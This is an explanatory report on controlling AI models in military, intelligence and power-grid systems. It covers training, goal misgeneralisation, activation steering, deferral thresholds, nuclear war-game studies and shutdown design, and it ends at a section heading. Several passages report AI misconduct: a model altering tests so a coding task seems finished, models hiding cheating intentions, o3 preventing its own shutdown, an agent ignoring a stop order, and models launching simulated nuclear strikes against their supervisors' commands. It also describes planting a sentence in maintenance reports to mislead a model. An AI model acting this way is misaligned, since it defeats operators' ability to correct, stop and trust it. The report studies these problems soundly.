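# Controllability and Resistance to Manipulation of AI Models in Critical National Systems

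## What it means to control an AI model and protect it from manipulation

Before governments trust an AI model with defence, intelligence or essential services, they look for controllability and robustness to manipulation. Controllability is the degree to which authorised people can direct a system, predict its behaviour within known limits, correct it and stop it. Robustness to manipulation is a system's ability to keep behaving as intended while someone deliberately tries to change its behaviour. Engineers have long wanted both properties in missiles and railway signals. Both are harder to achieve in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because nobody specifies their behaviour in advance. The US military nevertheless uses such models on a large scale, for office work and in its war with Iran, while the US government is still ordering research into how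 to control them.

### How a model gets its behaviour

A conventional program follows the instructions its programmers wrote, line by line. A large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, is a very long calculation that takes in text and produces probabilities for the next word. The result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random.

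Training sets them. The developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, withholds the next word and computes an error from the model's prediction, usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the right word. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7; a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The software then works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

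new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the error with respect to that weight)

Here η is a small step size. After training on trillions of words, the model can continue almost any text sensibly. In a second round of training, people write or grade example answers, and further adjustments make answers like the good ones more likely. This round teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

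A finished AI model is a set of numbers that has produced obedient answers in the cases the developer tried. It contains no written rule to obey the operator (the person or organisation authorised to direct a deployed system). How the model will act in untested cases is uncertain, and examining the numbers does little to help predict it.

Once the model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed, but the contents of its context window change. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time. It combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents the model has to read and the model's own output so far into one sequence. Markers show where each part begins, but the model learned to follow those markers in the same statistical way that it learned everything else. An outsider can therefore interfere mainly in two ways, by tampering with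 training to alter the weights or by getting text into the context window.

Tools turn a model into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Ordinary software checks the model's output for a request in a fixed format, such as a database query or a command to run on a computer. It carries out the request, adds the result to the context window and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the task ends. A person can still ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may already have acted on its mistake, for example by deleting a file.

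### Which systems count as critical

A critical national system is one whose failure could kill people, harm defence or intelligence work, or cut off an essential service. Whether a system is critical depends on how the model is used, so the same model can be part of both critical and non-critical systems. For example, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that defence staff can use a version of ChatGPT to fill in travel forms. That use is not critical, because a failure would only waste a few hours.

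The Maven Smart System, a military command system supplied by the US data company Palantir, began in 2017 as a narrow experiment in searching drone footage. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), it now combines satellite images, sensor data and reports on troop positions, and offers commanders options for striking targets. Claude, a model from Anthropic, let users question the system in ordinary language.

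Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos for intelligence work in June 2026. On government networks, an agent built at the Army's 101st Airborne Division by Captain Ryan Hetrick's team cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's generative AI task force. He is the only source for that figure in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. In a hypothetical power grid control room, a model reads maintenance reports and demand forecasts and advises engineers how much current each line can carry, and bad advice on a hot afternoon could black out a city.

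### Control: "reliable" and "governable"

*DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2020 announcement by the US Department of Defense, lists five principles, two of which concern control. Under "reliable", the department committed to giving each AI capability explicit, well-defined uses and to testing its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. Under "governable", it committed to building systems that fulfil their intended functions, with the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate any deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. General Jack Shanahan, then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said of the second principle in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* that there has to be a way to switch the system off.

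Neither definition fits a frontier model well. "Reliable" depends on a defined use, and a general-purpose model has no single one. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, point out that the Pentagon's older AI systems do one task and stay fixed, whereas generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so test results soon stop applying to the model in use. "Governable" depends on somebody noticing the unintended behaviour. A drone flying off course is easy to notice, but an intelligence summary that leaves out one paragraph looks like any other, so an analyst reading it would see no reason to use the off switch.

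The current official vocabulary is finer. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, separates four terms:

- reliability: performing as required, without failure, under given conditions;
- robustness: maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions;
- steerability: the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives;
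- controllability: the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

The memorandum uses "controllability" in a narrower sense than the one given at the start of this section, which also includes steerability (directing the system) and much of reliability (predicting it). The broader sense is more useful for judging a deployment, because an operator who can correct a system but cannot predict it will always be correcting it only after it has gone wrong.

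American allies have adopted similar language. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes reliability and governability among its principles and, like the Pentagon's text, links governability to disengaging or deactivating systems that behave in unintended ways. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy calls for systems that are demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but it classes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. Providers of such high-risk systems will have to ensure that a human can interrupt them and that they are resilient to outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour.

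### Robustness: how an attack differs from a fault

The White House memorandum's definition of robustness does not mention adversaries, so a model could meet it by coping with bad scans and unfamiliar accents. The memorandum mentions adversaries under incident response, where it lists "technical malfunctions" and "adversarial attacks" as separate causes of degraded performance. It is right to separate them, as the control room example shows.

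Suppose the model overlooks a warning about a damaged line in one out of every thousand maintenance reports. This is a fault, and engineers can measure its rate on past reports and decide whether that rate is acceptable. If it isn't, they can add a second model as a check. If the two models err independently and equally often, both will miss the same warning about once in a million reports.

Now suppose a hostile government has bribed a contractor who files those reports. He adds a sentence, addressed to whatever model reads the file, stating that the damage is repaired and that the line should count as fit for full load. He does it once, on the hottest day of the year, for the line that matters most. The measured rate of one in a thousand does not apply here, because it describes reports that nobody wrote to deceive. The second model may not help either, since a sentence that misleads one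 model may well mislead another with similar training. And unlike damaged equipment, the contractor can try different wording the next day if the engineers find the trick and block it.

Failures caused by attacks have no natural rate. How often they occur depends on an opponent's knowledge, goals and resources, so a system may have an excellent peacetime record because nobody has attacked it yet.

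Control and robustness also depend on each other. Training a model to follow instructions readily makes it easier to direct, but also easier to hijack if it cannot distinguish its operator's instructions from a stranger's. A model that resists all redirection would block its operator as well as attackers. Operators need a model that only authorised people can redirect, which is harder to build than one that follows all instructions or one that resists all redirection.

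### Why poor understanding stands in the way

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) gives the official reasoning for treating this as a research problem. It says the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood. Specialists know in general how language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. This can make a system's behaviour hard to predict, which can make advanced AI hard to use in defence, national security or other settings "where lives are at stake".

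The step from explanation to prediction is the one open to challenge, because people can predict many things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because trials had shown what it did. One could likewise test a model on thousands of cases and rely on the statistics. This approach works well when future cases resemble the test cases. It is much less reliable in war, where conditions are new and an enemy is trying to create situations the tests did not cover. The Action Plan's argument is therefore stronger for the uses it names than as a general claim about AI. The White House also worded it modestly, writing twice that a difficulty "can" arise and never saying in the passage that military use is impossible.

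The plan's remedy is a technology programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, that would work on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), control and robustness to attack. Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* notes that the plan recommends actions but does not order them. Two pages after its warning about unpredictability, the White House wrote that the United States must "aggressively adopt" AI in its armed forces.

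### What the US military already uses

Adoption has been fast. In December 2025 the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, a portal through which more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the number of users as of July 2026. Google's Gemini was the first model on the portal, and versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August. Vincent reports that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, and that ChatGPT is meant to support document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use kept Claude off the portal. Most of this work falls outside the definition of a critical system, although a logistics plan can matter a great deal in wartime.

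Maven clearly falls within it. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, in a campaign the Americans named Operation Epic Fury, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry, relying on Washington Post reporting, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets that day. They put the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that the campaign had reached 13,000 targets after one month. The difference matters little, because both totals imply a daily rate within the range of 300 to 500 targets that Newsmax cites from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

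Claude's share of this work is much less certain. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict* traces the first report of Claude's use to a single source who spoke to Reuters, and adds that its precise function remains classified. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Newsmax how Maven had performed. The public evidence supports the claim that a frontier model was part of a targeting system in a major war, but not any figure for how often the model was wrong or how often an officer overruled it.

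One thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. People may have had longer than that to check each one, because planners can prepare target lists long before a war, and HSToday credits the strikes on Iran's leaders to months of surveillance. Still, former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up. Kane and Chaudhry add that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates encourage officers to defer to them. If people can't keep up and tend to defer, they keep the formal power to correct the system but seldom have the time or inclination to use it.

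### Requirements that lag behind use

In NSPM-11, the White House requires national security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Three sections later, it orders the same agencies to prioritise research into technologies that enable those four properties, which suggests that the government does not yet have the technology to achieve them fully.

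The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, declared in its January AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what a model does and what its makers or users intend. The strategy calls for new models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. It lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. One of its lead projects is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from detecting a target to destroying it).

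The case for deploying quickly is serious. Delay can also kill soldiers if a rival fields better systems sooner, and units learn things from daily use that no laboratory would have thought to test. The argument is strongest for GenAI.mil, where most mistakes do little harm and users can report them. For targeting, it needs evidence that delay does more harm than error, and the strategy asserts this without providing any.

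Few people are available to gather such evidence. UA.News' *GAO*, a second-hand account of a report by Congress's audit office, reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI unit had three of its ten posts filled in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 actions in its implementation plan were unfinished that April. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also ordered the office that oversees weapons testing cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, though staffing has since partly recovered. Kane and Chaudhry complain that NSPM-11 names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. That is a little harsh, because the memorandum gives the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until early October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing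 and verification. But applying these methods will still require staff, and 30 days is a short time to apply one to a model that does many tasks.

The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes a later strategy that repeats the January trade-off and calls for language models and agents to run aboard warships and with Marine Corps expeditionary units. These systems would have to keep working when an enemy has jammed or cut communications, so nobody ashore could order them to stop.

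## Making a model do what its operator intends

When an enemy jams a warship's communications, a model on board has only its training and standing instructions to guide it. If either directs it towards something its operator doesn't want, it will fail even if the enemy does nothing else. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university teams that want to work on these problems, traces many AI failures to two causes. Goal misspecification means that the training target was wrong. Goal misgeneralisation means that the target was right, but the model learned a different goal that earned the same score until conditions changed.

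### Learning the wrong goal

Training requires a score, but what people want is often hard to score, so developers use a substitute they can measure. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of a robot arm that learned to grasp objects from human ratings. The raters watched through a camera and rewarded whatever looked like a successful grasp. Although nothing in the training malfunctioned, the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

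Language models find similar shortcuts. A model rewarded for writing code that passes automated tests may learn to exploit gaps in the tests. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered tests so that it seemed to have finished a coding task, even when it was told not to alter them.

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward matched the intended goal. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random locations, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it usually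 ignored the coin and continued to the right-hand end.

The agent was meant to get the coin, but it seemed to pursue going right instead. On every training level, going right led to the coin, so more training on those levels could not have separated the two goals. Going right was probably also easier to learn, since it doesn't require recognising a coin. Langosco and colleagues count a case as goal misgeneralisation when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new conditions but still behaves as if it is pursuing a goal, rather than moving about aimlessly.

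A success rate can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later experiment with the same game, an agent that only moved or jumped to the right at random got the coin 55.5% of the time, because it often bumped into the coin by chance. An agent trained on 100,000 levels did just 3.63 percentage points better. Someone who saw only its score of about 59% might have thought it was trying to reach the coin and often failing, when it was hardly seeking the coin.

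More varied training helps a good deal. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an independent replication, found that scattering the coin over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game. The agent learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been, and kept using location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large area. In all these cases, the researchers already knew which wrong goal to train against, which an operator of a real system usually doesn't know.

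Suppose a model learns to set power line limits from ten years of engineers' decisions. The engineers lowered the limits in hot weather, which in those records occurred only between June and September. The model could learn either "lower the limit in heat" or "lower the limit in summer" and score equally well on the records. In an April heatwave, a model that had learned the second rule would recommend the full spring load.

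An operator can tell which problem a model has by checking its original score in the new conditions. If the model still scores well but people are unhappy with the result, the scoring rule was wrong and someone has to rewrite it. If the score collapses while the model still acts competently, the training cases were too narrow. DARPA's guide makes this distinction slightly less clear, because it describes misgeneralisation as a capability that fails in a new situation. In the coin game, the capability survived and the goal was wrong. That is worse because, as CNAS points out, improving a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets may only make it better at finding them.

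### Changing the weights, the instructions or the calculation

Fine-tuning is further training on examples chosen for a particular job. An intelligence agency might take several thousand summaries that its analysts approved and adjust the weights until the model's summaries resemble them. The new weights apply to every later use. Testers hold back some examples and compare the model's performance on them before and after fine-tuning. They also repeat tests of unrelated skills, because every task uses the same weights and improving one skill can damage another.

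Fine-tuning is least reliable on tasks unlike its training examples. CNAS describes an Anthropic experiment on models that had learned to cheat for rewards. After standard safety training, they behaved well on prompts like those in the training but still misbehaved on other tasks. The cheating spread less into other behaviour when developers told the model during training that it was acceptable. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and training a model to stop writing down bad intentions may just hide them. Fine-tuning also applies to only one version of a model's weights, so the Pentagon's target of fielding new models within 30 days of release means repeating the tuning and the tests at the same pace.

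Instructions in a model's context window can be ranked, with the developer's rules first, then the operator's standing instructions, then the user's request. Training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. CNAS notes that leading developers now write specifications that set out such hierarchies. Suppose a grid operator's instructions forbid any recommendation above a line's rated load, and an engineer on shift asks for 110% of that load for an hour. The model should decline and give the reason. To measure this, testers write pairs of conflicting instructions and count how often the model follows the higher-ranked one. They also need to include harmless requests, because otherwise a model could score perfectly by refusing every user request.

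The ranking is a trained tendency, not an enforced rule like the file permissions on a computer, so it can fail on wording or situations that the training didn't cover. Military work makes the ranking harder to apply. CNAS observes that developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, while national security work can require withholding information, deceiving an adversary or using force, each only with authorisation. The model has to work out from text who has authorised what. Because the developer ranks highest, its policy can also lead the model to refuse an operator's lawful request, which is more a dispute about who holds control than a technical fault.

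Activation steering leaves both the weights and the instructions alone and alters the calculation while it runs:

h′ = h + αv

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers, h, for each word. The list is often several thousand numbers long. The steering direction v is a list of the same length. Researchers commonly compute it by running the model on two sets of prompts, such as cautious and reckless ones, averaging h over each set, and subtracting the reckless average from the cautious one. The strength α is a single number that sets how far to push the model towards caution, and a negative α pushes it towards recklessness. Adding α times v to h gives h′, which replaces h as the input to the remaining layers. For example, with three numbers instead of thousands, if h is (2, −1, 0.5), v is (0, 1, −0.5) and α is 2, then h′ is (2, 1, −0.5).

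Operators could switch activation steering on or off within a single answer, and DARPA lists it among the possible ways to correct an agent while it works. Testers try a range of values for α, because too small a value changes nothing and too large a value makes the text degenerate. At each value they record both the behaviour they want and the model's general ability. The direction v can also include unintended traits, such as length or formality if the cautious prompts happened to be longer or more formal than the reckless ones. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model normally lack.

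Anthropic, which has that access, used a related technique on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to inhibit the parts of the model associated with evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested). CNAS reports that the model then misbehaved more. This is decent evidence that internal interventions can change conduct, and also a reason for caution about any steering method judged only by tests.

### When the model should ask a person

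No steering method covers every situation, so a model also needs to hand over decisions that it is likely to get wrong. How likely is too likely depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the model's proposed action is right, D the cost of deferring to a person and E the cost of an error. Suppose for now that a right action costs nothing and the person always decides correctly. Acting then costs (1 − p) × E on average, and deferring costs D. Deferring is cheaper when

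(1 − p) × E > D, which rearranges to p < 1 − D/E.

If deferring carries a loss of 1 and an error a loss of 100, the threshold is 1 − 1/100, so the model should act only when p, the probability that acting is correct, is above 0.99.

This works only if the model's stated confidence is accurate. Suppose the model acts when its stated confidence is slightly above 0.99, but it is right only 95% of the time in such cases, an overstatement of about four percentage points. Each action then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 = 5, five times the loss of 1 from deferring.

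If the person also errs in a fraction q of cases, the expected loss from deferring is D + qE and the threshold falls to 1 − D/E − q. With a 2% human error rate, it drops from 0.99 to 0.97. The loss from deferring also grows as questions pile up. On a day with 1,000 targets, like the first day of the Iran campaign, a model that deferred on one in ten would give officers 100 decisions, and they would probably give the last less thought than the first.

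A model is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. Researchers sort its answers into bands by stated confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

The expected calibration error (ECE) is an average, so it can hide the error that matters most. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, and 500 of them carry a stated confidence of 0.99 but are right only 95% of the time. If the other confidence bands are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, which looks excellent, but the expected loss from acting on those 500 answers is five times the loss from deferring. A buyer should therefore ask for accuracy in the top band on the operator's own kind of task. To show with 95% confidence that this accuracy exceeds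 99%, a tester needs about 300 cases in a row without a mistake.

In early 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and asked models to state their confidence in each answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both got fewer than one in ten right and were heavily overconfident, with calibration errors above 80 percentage points. The collection excluded questions that models of the time could answer, which makes overconfidence look worse than it would on ordinary work.

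That September, OpenAI compared two of its own models, and the results bear more directly on deferral. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks first by correct answers. Under the penalties used above, however, it averages about 75 per question and the newer one about 26.5, while declining every question would average 1. These were hard questions, so the figures are weak evidence of either model's value on routine work, but they show that a model can improve greatly at deferring and still answer far too often for a setting where errors do serious damage.

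### What models do in simulated crises

War games test both steering and judgement in situations where a wrong recommendation could matter most. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) established the format. Eight copies of one model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly and in ways the researchers could not predict, and in rare cases they launched nuclear weapons.

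All these models are now obsolete, but the problem persisted in newer ones. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a later study of twelve models, including GPT-4o and o1. Some of them launched simulated nuclear strikes contrary to their supervisor's commands, a clear failure to follow ranked instructions. Stronger reasoning did not prevent it.

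Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that the alarm is premature. They repeated part of the 2024 game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and made changes that any staff officer could make. One was to lower the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word, from 1 to 0.01. This cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Instructing the model to think about de-escalation first, with the temperature still at 1, cut the score by 57% to 2.76 and eliminated nuclear attacks.

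The result deserves weight because it took so little effort to get. However, it covers only one model, one scenario and ten runs per setting, and the countries still escalated over the 14 days, though less. The game also didn't measure whether countries achieved their aims, so a prompt that made a model concede everything would have scored very well.

Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London, in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

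All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, but a rule that simulated accidents escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline is the most useful finding for anyone who has to approve a system. In games without a deadline, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 17% of cases and lost every contest against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75%. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have certified the model as cautious. Payne suspects that enough pressure can overcome the restraint created by safety training, but he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. He also acknowledges that each deadline came with its own scenario, so the time limit may not explain all of the difference.

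The deadline also made the models' forecasts less reliable. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions of its opponent's next move missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000 at all-out war. In one game with a deadline, Claude had a commanding lead with one turn left. It mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness, expected at most a nuclear demonstration, and lost when GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic attack. Claude's accurate forecasts in open-ended games would have given its operator too much confidence in its forecast here.

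The largest of these studies is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI. It tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios, varying the wording and the country each model advised. It asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

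Part of the gap between this result and Payne's 95% arises because his figure counts games rather than decisions. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of the games would include it. The rules of his game probably explain much of the rest. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and enough territory won the game, so escalation was partly good strategy.

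The main objection to this line of research is that a model that plays a ruthless president in a game may behave soberly when assisting a staff officer. Rivera and colleagues warn against using their results to predict how such systems would act in general, and Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format does not approximate real use. Real systems come with their own instructions, documents and human supervisors. Few studies compare models with humans. Jensen and colleagues do not, though they cite a 2024 US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

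Because of this objection, these percentages can't be used to estimate the probability of nuclear war. The objection is much weaker against the findings about stability, because those compare a model with itself. In the August study, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

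An operator could use disagreement between runs as a deferral rule, asking the model five times and referring the case to a person unless all the answers match. On these prompts, a person would have had to decide 57% of cases. The rule would still let through mistakes that a model repeats in all five runs. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five runs agreeing on 72% of prompts, and it also chose nuclear use most often.

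*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method exists for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. That seems right if verifying means proving, but operators can still measure how often a particular system gives dangerous advice on a particular task, provided they vary the deadlines, the wording and the countries involved.

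### Why identical models give different answers

Jensen and colleagues expected some variation, because they ran the models at a temperature of 1 and shuffled the options each time. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable next word, so the same weights and prompt should produce the same text. In September 2025 the American company Thinking Machines Lab tested this by running one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 distinct answers, according to Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions*.

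This happens because computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model performs enormous numbers of additions, and the differences are normally tiny. But when two candidate words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that word.

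The order in which a server adds numbers changes because of other people's requests. The server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Willison (2025), a software developer who wrote about the experiment, quotes the company's conclusion that the varying load on the server is the main cause, though many engineers had blamed the unpredictable timing of parallel processors. An operator's answer can thus depend on how busy the system is.

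Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the adding routines to split each sum the same way whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. The new routines are slower, and one task went from 26 seconds to 42, according to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. That delay is tolerable for an overnight intelligence report but perhaps not for air defence. LMSYS has since built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

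The 80 answers can differ in wording without being wrong, and most such differences are harmless. They matter when a different word makes an agent call a different tool or skip a check. Repeatable output doesn't make an answer correct, but it also helps after an accident, because investigators can rerun the same input and reproduce the failure.

The fix also doesn't cover every source of variation. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which two allied drones have the same model and the same rules, and each waits for a verification result before it passes on a sensor track. One drone's computer is hot and overloaded, so it misses the deadline and falls back on a different procedure. The article proposes replaying identical missions on each ally's hardware under varying heat, load and delay, and requiring identical permissions and safety limits while allowing the wording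 to differ. A late check should then only ever reduce the drone's authority to act.

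## Stopping a running system and limiting what it can do

A rule can cut a drone's authority whenever a check arrives late, without anyone watching. Most plans for controlling AI instead depend on a person to watch the system and intervene when it goes wrong. People are slower than software, so the damage depends largely on how much the system can do before someone stops it.

### How long an override takes

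Suppose an agent manages user accounts on a military network at 20 actions a minute, and it starts locking out the wrong people. If its supervisor needs 40 seconds to notice and stop it, the agent will wrongly lock out about 13 more people in that time. With 700 such agents running at once, about 9,300 people would lose access.

In those 40 seconds, the supervisor must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide to intervene and act. Bringing the system to a safe state can then take hours, because somebody has to find and restore the accounts.

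Noticing is often the slowest step. If each wrong lockout has a 5% chance of catching the supervisor's eye, the agent will make 20 of them on average before he notices, so noticing alone takes a minute. Some failures also hide the evidence that something is wrong. In August 2003, alarm software failed in an Ohio power company's control room, and the operators didn't realise for more than an hour. The blackout that followed cut off power to about 50 million people. An attacker can also hide the evidence deliberately. While the Stuxnet malware was damaging Iranian uranium centrifuges, the plant's monitoring screens showed normal readings.

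A supervisor needs longer to understand an agent's behavior than a simple machine's, because an odd action may be an error or a sensible move whose reason the supervisor hasn't seen. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for governing military agents, describes how an operator's picture of a long-running agent goes out of date, until corrections no longer fit what the agent is doing. It recommends that agents send a summary of their state at fixed intervals and after any significant change, and take only reversible actions if a check-in fails. At the paper's example interval of 15 minutes, an agent taking 20 actions a minute would take 300 actions between scheduled summaries.

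A supervisor who isn't sure whether a system is malfunctioning still has to decide whether to stop it. The reasoning is the same as when a model decides whether to ask a person. If stopping the system does a tenth as much harm as letting a malfunction run, he should stop it as soon as he thinks a malfunction is more than 10% likely. Few people act on a suspicion that weak, particularly if their superiors will ask why they switched off a working system during an attack.

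An order to stop can fail because jamming blocks it or because the agent receives it and carries on. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, used her phone to tell an agent to stop deleting emails from her inbox. It kept going, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, instructed OpenAI's o3 to allow itself to be shut down, and o3 still prevented the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. The test was artificial, but it shows that an explicit instruction doesn't guarantee compliance. Sahoo describes a less visible failure, in which an agent acknowledges a correction but fits it into its old plan with little change.

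In all of these failures, stopping the system depends on the model's cooperation. Operators can avoid this dependence with a control that halts the ordinary software carrying out the agent's requests. Such a control works whatever the model writes, provided the agent can't alter it. Designs that separate instructions from data help with a related problem, in which a stranger's text overrides the operator's instructions.

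An operator can also slow the agent down. To allow at most one action in 40 seconds, the operator would have to limit the agent to 1.5 actions a minute, which gives up most of the advantage of using an agent. Applying this limit only to actions that are hard to undo makes more sense.

### When switching off does harm

Stopping an agent that sorts email is safe because the remaining email stays where it is. Stopping other systems can be dangerous. An F-16 fighter is aerodynamically unstable, so its computers must adjust the control surfaces many times a second, and a pilot who switched them off in flight would lose control of the aircraft within moments. A nuclear reactor still produces about 6% of its full-power heat just after the chain reaction stops, so it needs continued cooling.

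A power grid must match generation to demand from second to second. Suppose an AI system directs batteries that are supplying 500 megawatts on a hot evening, and an engineer cuts it off because one of its decisions looks wrong. If the batteries stop too, the grid loses 500 megawatts at once and its frequency falls. If it falls far enough, protective relays disconnect whole districts to save the rest of the network. The engineer would do better to hold the batteries at their current output, let a simpler program take over and only then disconnect the AI.

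The same thing can happen with data alone. If an agent is moving 10,000 personnel records between two databases and someone halts it after 6,000, neither database is complete. Programmers deal with this by grouping changes so that either all or none take effect, and by keeping a copy of the data from before the work began.

Handing control to a person is also risky, because a pilot or grid engineer who has only been watching must first find out what state the system is in, and skills fade when automation does the job every day. Human takeover is a credible fallback only if somebody has measured how long it takes and shown that the system can tolerate that delay.

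### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

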